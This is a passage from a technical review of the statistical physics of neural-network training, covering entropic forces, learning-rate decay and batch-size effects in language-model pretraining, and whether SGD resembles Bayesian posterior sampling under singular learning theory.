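The last term is the entropic force. It pushes s towards smaller a, where the valley is wider. The slow weight therefore moves as if its loss were c(s) + (T/2) log a(s).

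If the valley narrows downstream, the entropic force opposes progress. For example, if c(s) = −0.01s and a(s) = eˢ, the river's slope pushes the weights downstream with a force of 0.01, and the entropic force pushes them upstream with a force of T/2. Above T = 0.02 the weights move upstream even though the river slopes downstream, and cooling below that temperature lets them move downstream again.

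The form of the force depends on the noise. Under label noise, the variance of x is the same everywhere, so the force is proportional to a′(s) instead of a′(s)/a(s). This is the drift that Blanc and colleagues found.

### Neural thermodynamic laws

In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) solve the two-weight model for SGD and for sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly η against the sign of its gradient. Sign descent is Adam without its running averages. They match the split between river and valley with the first law of thermodynamics, the equal shares of T/2 with the equipartition theorem, and the entropic force with the gradient of an entropy. When the learning rate drops from one constant value to another, the excess loss approaches its new level exponentially, which they compare to heat flowing from a hot object to a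 cold one.

Much of this renames the behaviour of a quadratic bowl, but two predictions could be tested on a real model. Under sign descent, each steep direction adds √(π/32) ση ≈ 0.31ση to the loss, where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. The final loss should therefore be a straight line in the final learning rate. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, for 10,000 steps using Adam. The learning rate was 0.0006 in the stable phase and then fell over the last 1,000 steps to a final value η_min, which they varied. For larger values of η_min, the validation loss followed

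loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min.

At η_min = 0.0006, the second term is 0.066. From a measured noise level of about 0.00007, they calculate that the network has 5 million steep directions, equal to 4% of its parameter count.

The straight-line fit supports the idea that part of the loss comes from fluctuations and shrinks as the learning rate falls. The figure of 5 million is much less certain, because it assumes equal noise in every direction and there was no independent count to compare it with. The batch size was also fixed, so the fit doesn't show how the excess loss depends on B.

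The line failed at low rates. The loss was lowest at η_min ≈ 0.00005 and rose again below that, which Liu and colleagues attribute to cooling too quickly. The learning rate sets both the temperature and the speed of the response, so a very low rate freezes the weights before they reach the bottom. For SGD in a bowl of curvature a, starting from equilibrium at rate η, the fastest way to reduce the loss is

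ηₖ = (η/2)/(1 + aηk/2),

where k counts steps from the start of the decay. The rate first halves abruptly and then falls roughly as 1/k. At every step the excess loss is about twice its equilibrium value for the current rate, so the fastest cooling deliberately keeps the weights out of equilibrium. The best schedule also depends on a, and flatter directions need longer.

To look for the entropic force, Liu and colleagues compared stable learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012. All runs moved to a final rate of 0.0006 over 3,000 steps, so the thermal part of the loss should have been the same. Without an entropic force, a run's final loss should depend only on the sum of its learning rates. The three curves nearly coincided when plotted against this sum, though losses were slightly lower at the smaller stable rates. This suggests the valley narrows only slightly downstream, at least early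 in training. The test is indirect because other errors in the continuous theory could also separate the curves or hide a separation.

### Why the loss drops when the learning rate falls

Under a warmup–stable–decay schedule, the loss stays relatively high while the learning rate is held constant, then drops sharply as the rate decays. The usual alternative, a cosine schedule, lowers the rate gradually throughout training. Its loss is lower for most of the run but often higher at the end.

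The river-valley model explains this. In the example with ten steep directions, cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces their contribution to the loss from 0.05 to 0.005. It also makes progress along the river ten times slower, so an early cut gives a lower loss at first but a higher one later. During the stable phase, fluctuations partly hide the progress along the river, and the loss falls to reflect that progress when the learning rate decays.

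Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by measuring the loss along the straight line between checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, the loss was lower between the checkpoints than at either end. When the rate decayed over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second. The valley model predicts this pattern, because the variance across the valley is half as large midway between two independent positions, so the fluctuations add half as much loss there. In related work cited by *AMUSE* (2026), Song and colleagues found that training loss fell when updates were restricted to the flatter directions, but not when they were restricted to the steepest ones.

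If learning-rate decay mostly cools the network, raising the rate again should do little lasting harm. Wen and colleagues tested this on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, lowering the rate near 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens and raising it again after the first two decays. At all three points, the losses were within 0.006 of those from separate runs with cosine schedules. On the 0.6-billion model, repeated cosine cycles, which spend much more time at low rates, ended with a loss about 0.04 higher. This fits the prediction that progress depends on the sum of the learning rates.

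They suggest that the steep directions come from unpredictable tokens. In a toy language, a model predicts a resident's name from the name of a city. Near the best fit, the trace of the Hessian for one city is 1 − Σp², where the sum is over the probabilities p of the names. The trace is 0 if everyone has the same name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on such data, lowering the learning rate helped more for cities with less predictable names, with a rank correlation of 0.388.

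This result fits uneven noise better than equal shares of loss across directions. When the model predicts the correct probabilities, the noise covariance equals the Hessian, by the identity from the section on noise. The loss then fluctuates more along steep directions, and cooling reduces it more there.

### Noise or overshooting?

The same drop can occur without noise. If L = |x|, the slope is always 1 or −1, and gradient descent ends up jumping between two points on opposite sides of the minimum, a distance η apart. The average loss is then η/2, so halving η halves it, as in the thermal model. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mentions a theory of this kind, in which an upper bound on the loss for non-smooth convex functions reproduces the shape of the warmup–stable–decay curve. Neither that match nor the straight line in GPT-2 can distinguish overshooting from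 thermal noise. The valley between checkpoints can't either, because averaging also cancels a regular oscillation.

Changing the batch size is a better test. A larger batch reduces the noise but doesn't stop the steps from overshooting. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, used AdamW to train LLaMA-type models, mainly of 93 and 170 million parameters. After 10 billion tokens, they changed the settings in four ways:

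| Change | Learning rate | Batch size | Loss curve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rate cut | Divided by 16 | Same | Nearly identical to the next two |
| Large batch increase | Same | Multiplied by 16 | Nearly identical |
| Both | Divided by 4 | Multiplied by 4 | Nearly identical |
| Small rate cut | Divided by 4 | Same | Clearly different |

The second row is strong evidence that noise caused most of the drop in these runs, because the loss fell without any cut in the learning rate.

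Overshooting may matter more at large batch sizes. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, cancelled its negative curvature and simulated training at several learning rates. They classified the network as at the edge of stability if the simulation diverged at a learning rate just above the one actually used.

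Many checkpoints were at the edge of stability. In one set of runs, networks spent more of their training there at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 than at 256. Below a threshold, later checkpoints stayed stable at every learning rate tested. Across five data sets, a higher threshold was associated with a higher critical batch size. Lowering the learning rate moved networks away from the edge, and after a large enough cut they didn't return during the run.

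Noise and overshooting also reinforce each other. For a quadratic bowl, the exact formula gives fluctuations four times the Langevin value when ηh = 1.5, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. Lowering the learning rate from there reduces the loss by more than the linear formula predicts.

Cai and colleagues also found persistent negative curvature, usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature. Along a direction of curvature −0.1, a quadratic approximation multiplies any displacement by 1 + 0.1η at each step, where η is the learning rate. The displacement therefore keeps growing, and there is no stationary distribution at any learning rate. The real networks stayed stable because the curvature changed as the weights moved. Local equilibrium can therefore describe the steep directions, but not a single quadratic approximation that covers all the weights.

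### Temperature under Adam

Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, which is about σ = √(c/B) when noise dominates, with c the single-example noise variance as before. Ignoring momentum, a step is then roughly

θ′ = θ − (η/σ)(∇L + ξ).

The noise ξ has standard deviation σ, so the random part of the step has standard deviation η at any batch size. The kicks have the strength of Langevin noise with a diffusion rate of η²/2 per step, while the drift is η/σ times the slope. Their ratio is the temperature:

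T = ησ/2 = (η/2)√(c/B).

Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the temperature under Adam, whereas under SGD it divides it by four.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* derives the first stochastic differential equations proven to approximate Adam and its simpler relative RMSprop. In these equations, k steps at learning rate η cover kη² units of time, instead of kη as in SGD. If the batch size quadruples, doubling η and taking a quarter as many steps preserves both the total drift and the total noise. The proof requires the noise to dominate the gradient, and the paper shows that no such equation exists in the opposite case.

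*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives equations that don't need this condition. For sign descent, the paper finds that a weight far from the minimum moves at constant speed, while near the minimum its drift is proportional to the gradient divided by the noise. More noise therefore slows the approach, which doesn't happen under SGD. But the remaining loss grows only in proportion to σ, not σ². Very large kicks also matter less because sign descent discards their size. Changing the noise from Gaussian to a distribution with infinite variance reduced the drift near the minimum by only about 11%.

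For AdamW with weight decay λ, their stationary variance in a direction of curvature h is

v = ησ/(2(h + λσ)).

Without weight decay this is T/h. With weight decay it is η/(2λ) in a completely flat direction, so the weights don't spread without limit. The losses predicted by the equations agreed well with those of actual optimisers on small networks, including a transformer that classified digits.

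Adam still doesn't give the whole network a single temperature. It makes the noise in the updates equally strong for every weight, but it also makes weights with noisier gradients respond less to the slope of the loss. As under SGD, a probability current circulates if the loss couples two weights whose gradient noise is independent but differs in strength.

### Which batch-size rule holds?

Several experiments support the square-root rule. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) extended it to AdamW by scaling both η and λ as √B. In the paper's language models, the best settings at one batch size worked at others only when the rule was applied. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* cites language-model experiments in which the best learning rate grew roughly as √B for both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser.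 *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that rescaling settings according to AdamW's differential equation kept the loss constant across batch sizes below the critical one.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is hard to reconcile with this rule. If T is proportional to η/√B, making the batch 16 times larger should have the same effect as dividing the learning rate by four. In the experiment, it matched dividing the learning rate by 16, as it would if T were proportional to η/B. Their theory gives η/B because it holds Adam's divisors fixed, but Adam updates them continually. The divisors might barely change if the average gradient were already larger than the noise, but the loss curves don't show whether it was. Meterez and colleagues' schedules, however, matched under the square-root rule. The right exponent probably depends on how much of the gradient is noise.

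Zhou and colleagues interpret their results with a Boltzmann distribution over whole basins. In their formula, the probability of a basin is proportional to exp(−F/T), with

F = L + (T/2) log det H.

L and H are the loss and Hessian at the bottom of the basin. The formula applies only if training lasts long enough for the weights to move repeatedly between basins, and the experiments do not show that this happens. The second term is also the entropic force for many steep directions, which requires only local equilibrium within one valley.

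They trained a 170-million-parameter model for 20,480 steps at batch sizes from 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Small batches led to a higher loss and a wider valley, as either account would predict. They measured the width by how much the loss changed when they moved the weights a fixed distance in a random direction. However, noise also increases the norm of the weights in front of normalisation layers, and the loss changes more slowly around weights with a larger norm, so some of the apparent widening could come from this effect.

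### How much of its past a run forgets

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues doubled or quadrupled the batch size at different points in training. For each new batch size, the loss curves soon merged, regardless of when the change was made. They say their theory can't fully explain this. A river-valley model can if batch size doesn't affect speed along the river, because the steep directions quickly adjust to the new noise and equal numbers of steps give equal progress. This is good evidence that the loss soon stops depending on the earlier noise level, but we can infer little from it about whether the weights do too.

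Flat directions can retain effects from much earlier in training. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) gives an example with one steep direction and one flat one, where all the initial error is in the steep direction. Mini-batch noise transfers some of this error to the flat direction, and large early steps transfer more. Warmup makes those steps smaller, so the steep error lasts longer and the run does worse at first. The run does better later because less error has reached the flat direction, where it would take far longer to disappear.

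Weight decay also limits memory, over the timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps described in the previous section. Zhou and colleagues used η ≈ 0.00098 and λ = 0.1, which gives a timescale of 10,240 steps. Their runs lasted 20,480 steps, or only two timescales, so about 14% of each initial weight's direct contribution remained at the end, ignoring warmup. The runs in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) were much shorter, at 2,000 steps and 1 billion tokens, and weight decay did not help significantly.

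Training for longer does not necessarily make a network forget more of its initial weights, because developers often adjust weight decay to the length of the run. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, the developers choose λ by setting the timescale of forgetting to a fraction of the training budget. With a fixed fraction, doubling the number of steps also doubles the time the network takes to forget its initial weights.

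## Whether trained networks resemble Bayesian posterior samples

SGLD aims to sample the Bayesian posterior, which is a Boltzmann distribution over weights at temperature T = 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The loss in this distribution includes a term for the prior, which is the distribution of the weights before any data are observed.

At any temperature other than 1/N, the Boltzmann distribution is a tempered posterior, and below 1/N it is also called a cold posterior. Some papers sum the losses instead of averaging them, in which case the Boltzmann distribution equals the Bayesian posterior at temperature 1.

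For square loss, *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) matches the Langevin distribution at temperature T term by term to a Bayesian posterior. If the loss is the summed squared error and weight decay has strength γ, the distribution is exactly the posterior for Gaussian noise of variance T/2 on the targets and a prior of variance T/γ on the weights. At T = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, these variances are 0.01 and 0.2. Changing the temperature therefore changes the assumed noise and prior, but the result is still an ordinary posterior. Cross-entropy has no noise variance to adjust, because the network's outputs are already probabilities.

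Physicists have used this distribution to study learning since around 1990. Haim Sompolinsky, Naftali Tishby and others calculated how well a typical network drawn from it would perform on new examples. They assumed the distribution, or an artificially noisy training rule that reaches it, but did not claim that ordinary training reaches it. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) also calculates with the posterior, and notes that the noise in simple Langevin training is independent and Gaussian, unlike the noise in SGD.

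Three claims about SGD and the posterior are easy to confuse. The strongest is that SGD samples the posterior over weights. A weaker one is that SGD finds each function with about the same probability as the function has under the posterior, even if the weights are distributed differently. The weakest is that the posterior is a useful reference for theory, whatever SGD does.

The claim about weights has little support. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that the claim would require constant, isotropic gradient noise, which real networks don't have. The temperature would also have to equal 1/N, whereas SGD's depends on η/B. Mandt and colleagues could tune constant-rate SGD to approximate a posterior, but only near a minimum where the loss is quadratic. The claim about functions is harder to dismiss, because very different weights can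 compute the same function.

### Counting functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the claim about functions directly. They defined a function by the labels a network gives to a small test set, usually 100 examples. In their main experiment, the network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions on 100 test images.

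To estimate SGD's probabilities, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times on the same 10,000 images. Each run started from new random weights and stopped after the first epoch with no training errors. They then counted how often the trained networks produced each labelling of the test images.

The posterior is harder to sample, because random weights almost never classify 10,000 images correctly. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, so Mingard and colleagues modeled the network as a Gaussian process. They conditioned it on the training targets, sampled its outputs on the test images a million times, and converted each sample to labels. This works for square loss, but cross-entropy required a further approximation.

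The two methods agreed closely. They had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, and a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each distribution. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found that the probabilities correlated well for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on radar data, mostly with variants of SGD such as Adam. With cross-entropy, the two probabilities differed more, possibly because of the extra approximation. On the digits, the correlation became stronger as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

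The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so they could estimate a function's probability well from the error rates for individual images. To a first approximation, agreement about the functions therefore means agreement about 100 error rates. Two quite different learners could produce much of this agreement if they tended to misclassify the same few digits.

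Test error also depended on the optimiser's settings. With Adam and cross-entropy, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't explain this change. The correlation also weakened when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The shared functions still made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, so training had found many functions that are very unlikely under the posterior. Test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

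### Agreement without equilibrium

Even if trained networks and Bayesian posterior samples had exactly the same distribution over functions, this would not show that SGD had equilibrated. Suppose a linear model has two weights, with a standard Gaussian prior on each, and the data require θ₁ = 1 but do not constrain θ₂. Gradient descent moves θ₁ to 1 and leaves θ₂ where it started. If the initial weights are drawn from the prior, the final weights have θ₁ = 1 and a standard Gaussian distribution for θ₂, which is exactly the posterior for noiseless data. Each run stops at a minimum, and all the randomness comes from the initial weights. Alexander Matthews and colleagues showed in 2017 that this way of sampling the posterior works for linear regression in general.

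In other models, the result can depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the training time goes to infinity. If the loss has two valleys, a run without noise stays in the one where it starts, however long it lasts. With a little noise and unlimited time, the distribution of the weights converges to the posterior, and lowering the temperature then concentrates it in the deeper valley. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) distinguishes gradient flow from the low-temperature limit of a posterior in this way.

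Mingard and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't need a steady state. If one function occupies a vastly larger volume of weight space than another, more starting points probably lead to it. They compare this to evolution, where a search often finds the most common structures first. The comparison suits their experiments, which stopped at the first perfect fit. They also warn that arguments from statistical mechanics may hold only on "prohibitively long time-scales".

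### Exact sampling and cold posteriors

The Gaussian process only approximates the posterior of a finite network. Hybrid Monte Carlo, also called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, can in principle sample the true posterior. It gives the weights random momenta, lets them move over the loss landscape without friction for a while, and then accepts or rejects the new position according to the numerical error in total energy. The acceptance rule ensures detailed balance, but each step of the motion requires the gradient on the whole training set.

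In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posteriors of modern networks, including a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using an enormous amount of computation. Averaging the samples' predictions gave better accuracy than ordinary training or an ensemble of separately trained networks. The ensemble's predictions differed noticeably from the posterior's, by about as much as those of ordinary SGLD. The posterior also did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. SGD and the posterior can therefore both generalise well and still behave differently.

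Temperature complicates the comparison. Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that averaging over the standard posterior predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, while averaging over a much colder posterior predicted better. Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of this "cold-posterior effect" and attributed the earlier result largely to data augmentation, which trains the network on shifted or flipped copies of the images. These copies make it unclear how many independent examples there are, and so what the standard temperature should be. A cold posterior's good predictions also don't show that SGD samples from it.

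### Random guessing against gradient descent

For very small data sets, researchers can sample a finite network's posterior by drawing random weights until they fit every example. They use this method, called Guess and Check, to test the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't. The hypothesis concerns total volume, so each good minimum can be small if there are many of them, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out.

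An early study by Chiang and colleagues found similar accuracy for SGD and Guess and Check, which samples random networks and keeps those that fit the training data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traces this result to the initial weights, which were so large that the loss nearly vanished as soon as the network classified every example correctly, and SGD then stopped improving. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and compared them with 2,000 random networks that fitted the same images. With the original initialisation, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while random sampling hardly changed.

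Greater width improved SGD but barely affected random sampling, whereas greater depth harmed both similarly. This is strong evidence that SGD adds its own bias when data are scarce. However, Guess and Check weights all perfect fits equally, while SGD on cross-entropy keeps widening the margin between the classes. A posterior based on cross-entropy would also favour wide margins, so SGD might differ less from it.

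Peleg and Hein also object that Mingard and colleagues' approximation requires infinite width. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that width can reverse the result. They study recovering a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, using a product of trainable matrices. As the trainable matrices get wider, a random solution that fits the measurements becomes no better than one chosen without using them. In the linear case, this happens because each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, so different entries become independent Gaussians and the measured ones give no information about the rest. Earlier results show that gradient descent from small initial weights can still recover the matrix.

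Adding depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for linear networks with suitably normalised Gaussian weights, random fits generalise better as the number of layers grows, and generalise perfectly in the limit of infinite depth. A product of many random matrices tends to have one dominant singular value, so the prior already favours low rank. Whether SGD is needed can therefore depend on the network's shape as well as the data.

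The conflicting experiments also used very different amounts of data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) covers sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, so volume was the number of weight settings.

They counted these settings with the Wang–Landau algorithm. It takes a random walk through weight space while keeping a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the algorithm repeats the process with smaller adjustments. This lets it measure regions far too rare to find by sampling weights at random.

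Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew, across three architectures and two image collections. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had already found that most of the low-loss volume had very high test accuracy for a small network trained on a spiral-shaped data set. The shrinking advantage makes the disagreement between results from 16 images and from 10,000 less puzzling. But some shrinkage is inevitable, since the gap can't exceed the error that remains. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the two methods choose the same functions.

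### Why degenerate solutions gain weight

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the posterior divides its probability between regions of weight space. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which Larsson used to rank parts of the zero-loss set. In the rest of this section, λ is this coefficient, not weight decay, and n is the number of training examples.

Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, apart from a possible power of log(1/ε).

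| Loss near the minimum | Low-loss volume scales as | λ |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | ε | 1 |
| x², with y free | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| x²y², where the valleys cross | ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 |
| x⁴, with y free | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

If the loss around a minimum is quadratic in every direction, a network with d weights has λ = d/2. Directions in which the loss is flat or rises more slowly than quadratically lower λ, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

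The posterior factor exp(−nL) suppresses weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. What remains has a volume of about n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm of the region's total probability, before normalisation, gives its free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the minimum. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use this formula to compare basins. If two basins fit equally well but one has a λ that is smaller by 5, that basin gains a factor of n⁵ in probability, or 10²⁰ for 10,000 examples.

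A better fit can outweigh this advantage. If the more degenerate basin has a loss higher by 0.01 but a λ lower by 10, the two basins are equally probable at about 9,100 examples, where 0.01n = 10 log n. The posterior favours the degenerate basin at a few thousand examples and the better-fitting one above that threshold. In singular learning theory, this switch is called a phase transition.

Under the theory's assumptions, a smaller λ also means that Bayesian averaging has lower error on new data. But the theorem concerns the posterior as n grows, while SGD moves over the loss of one fixed training set. Larsson describes connecting the two rigorously as an open problem. SGD can also stop at degenerate points because its gradients vanish there, so a low λ does not prove that SGD is sampling from the posterior.

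### Diffusion through a porous landscape

Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to connect the two with their porous-medium model of late training. A particle in a porous rock keeps entering dead ends, so its typical displacement grows more slowly than the t^(1/2) of ordinary diffusion. They propose that SGD's displacement grows as

t^(dₛ/(2λ)),

where the spectral dimension dₛ describes how quickly the motion reaches new places.

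They then replace the complicated noise with a single diffusion coefficient,

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ),

where ξ is the length scale over which they average the landscape. In a region where λ and D are nearly constant, the steady state is proportional to exp(−γL/D), with γ the strength of the downhill drift. This is a local Boltzmann distribution whose temperature D/γ depends on λ. It differs from the posterior because SGD can reach some regions more easily than others.

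Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that the displacement law fitted small language models and image classifiers with r² values of at least 0.98. But they calculated dₛ from the same displacement curves, so the good fits show only that the curves were close to power laws. The theory predicts that dₛ can't exceed λ, which is equivalent to the weights spreading no faster than in ordinary diffusion. For ResNet18 the fitted exponent was about 0.004, so a millionfold increase in the number of steps would increase the displacement by less than 6%. Such a curve is very hard to tell apart from one that levels off.

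To compare SGD with the posterior, they trained many small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. After they grouped the solutions into clusters, SGD's frequencies across the clusters differed from the posterior's, but the two distributions nearly matched once the theory's correction was applied, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they chose ξ by comparing the theory with SGD's observed frequencies. Their value, 0.5, also makes diffusion faster where λ is high, whereas their discussion assumes it is slower there.

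The theory assumes a steady state, large batches and plain SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that noise could instead maintain a steady state with probability currents, and they leave open how long it takes to reach a steady state.

### Grokking as a change of basin

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new examples for a long time, then suddenly improves. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a basin of solutions that memorise the training data to a more degenerate basin of solutions that generalise. They study networks with one hidden layer of K units that square their inputs, trained to add two numbers modulo a prime p.

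For a typical exact solution of this kind that uses all its hidden units, they derive

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The network has 3pK weights, so λ is half the number of weights left after subtracting one per unit for its rescaling symmetry. With p = 23 and K = 50, λ is 1,700. A solution that needs only 25 distinct units would have a λ of 850 if it met the theorem's other conditions, and therefore a much lower free energy at the same loss.

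Cullen and colleagues distinguish which basin the posterior favours from when SGD moves there. The formula addresses only which basin is favoured. The number of examples, n, stays fixed during grokking, so SGD's move can't be the phase transition that occurs as n grows. For the timing, they rely on experiments in which estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalisation and correlated with the severity of grokking.

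This makes λ useful for describing the change, but it doesn't show that the network moved because it was sampling a posterior. Weight decay, which is part of the loss in the analysis, could also push the network towards the simpler solution. The formula for F is also meant for large n, and with p = 23 there are only 529 possible sums, far fewer than the 3,450 weights in the example.

### A Langevin sampler for large networks

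Even if SGD doesn't sample the Boltzmann distribution, a modified algorithm might. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that still uses mini-batches but controls their noise. It periodically measures the variance of each weight's mini-batch gradient, then adds only the artificial noise still needed to bring that weight to the chosen temperature.

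This corrects the strength of the noise but not the correlations between weights, which would take too much computation. To make these correlations negligible, the algorithm gives each weight an artificial mass. Weights with noisier gradients get larger masses and move more slowly, which keeps mini-batch noise to a small fraction of the total. SGLD instead has to reduce the step size for every weight.

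Zambon and colleagues checked the method against hybrid Monte Carlo on a network with 11,160 weights. At each temperature, the average loss, squared weight norm and training error agreed to within about 2%, with slightly larger differences in the loss at low temperatures. This is a good check of local sampling, but both methods started from the same trained weights, so they could agree even if neither left that part of the landscape. Agreement on three averages also doesn't show that the whole distributions match.

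They then sampled a network with 1,006,110 weights, which hybrid Monte Carlo hardly moved. The network had to sort artificial vectors into ten classes. Random errors in the vectors put about 10% of them closer to another class than to their own. At T = 10⁻⁷, the network overfitted, with an error of 1.4% on the training set and about 17% on new data. Near T = 2 × 10⁻⁷, the test error dropped abruptly, and just above that temperature it was 11.3%. Ordinary training with Adam, stopped before it began to overfit, reached 11.2%.

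The training set had five examples per weight, or about five million, so the standard posterior temperature is 1/N ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷. The drop occurs almost exactly at that temperature. The good range extends to about five times that temperature, and colder samples do worse, which is the opposite of a cold-posterior effect. On Fashion-MNIST, with at most 60,000 examples, the standard temperature is at least 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The steady test error of about 20% was reported at temperatures at least 30 times lower, so that experiment doesn't show how the standard posterior performs.

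These results show that Boltzmann sampling can generalise about as well as ordinary training at this scale, without early stopping, but not that the two find the same functions. There was no exact check at a million weights.

### Local sampling as a probe

Interpretability researchers, who study what networks have learned, use Langevin sampling in another way. They take a trained network with weights θ\* and start a separate sampler there to estimate the learning coefficient. Near a minimum, a Boltzmann distribution at temperature T has an average loss of about L(θ\*) + λT. In a bowl, this is the familiar excess of T/2 per direction. Rearranging gives the estimator

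λ ≈ (⟨L⟩ − L(θ\*))/T,

where the brackets mean an average over the samples. The usual temperature is T = log n/n. With 10,000 examples this is about 0.00092, so if sampling raises the average loss by 0.046, the estimate of λ is 50.

A penalty on the distance from θ\* keeps the sampler nearby. Only this sampler has to settle in the small region around θ\*, under its own noise and temperature. The estimate of λ measures the shape of the landscape there, just as a Hessian measures its curvature, so the same θ\* would have the same λ whether the training run that produced it had come to rest, had circulating currents or was still far from any steady state.

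The local sampler can still fail. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the usual convergence proofs for Langevin samplers don't apply to degenerate landscapes, where the gradient can grow too quickly. For the loss θ⁴/4, a gradient step multiplies θ by 1 − ηθ². At η = 0.01, a weight beyond about 14 in either direction overshoots zero and lands farther away with each step, and noise will eventually push a sampler that far. The spring makes this less likely, but nobody has proved that local sampling is accurate in neural networks.

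Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested samplers on deep linear networks, for which the exact value of λ can be calculated. They compared five algorithms on models with up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. The results are good evidence that local sampling can recover real geometric information at that scale, though a transformer's loss landscape may be harder to sample.

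The theory behind the estimator also assumes that θ\* is a local minimum. If a checkpoint from the middle of training is still on a slope, the sampler can find lower losses nearby, and the estimate may be too low or even negative. If the estimates are reliable, a fall in λ between two checkpoints shows that the network has moved to a more degenerate region. Concluding that it moved there because the posterior gives such regions more probability would also require evidence about the training dynamics.
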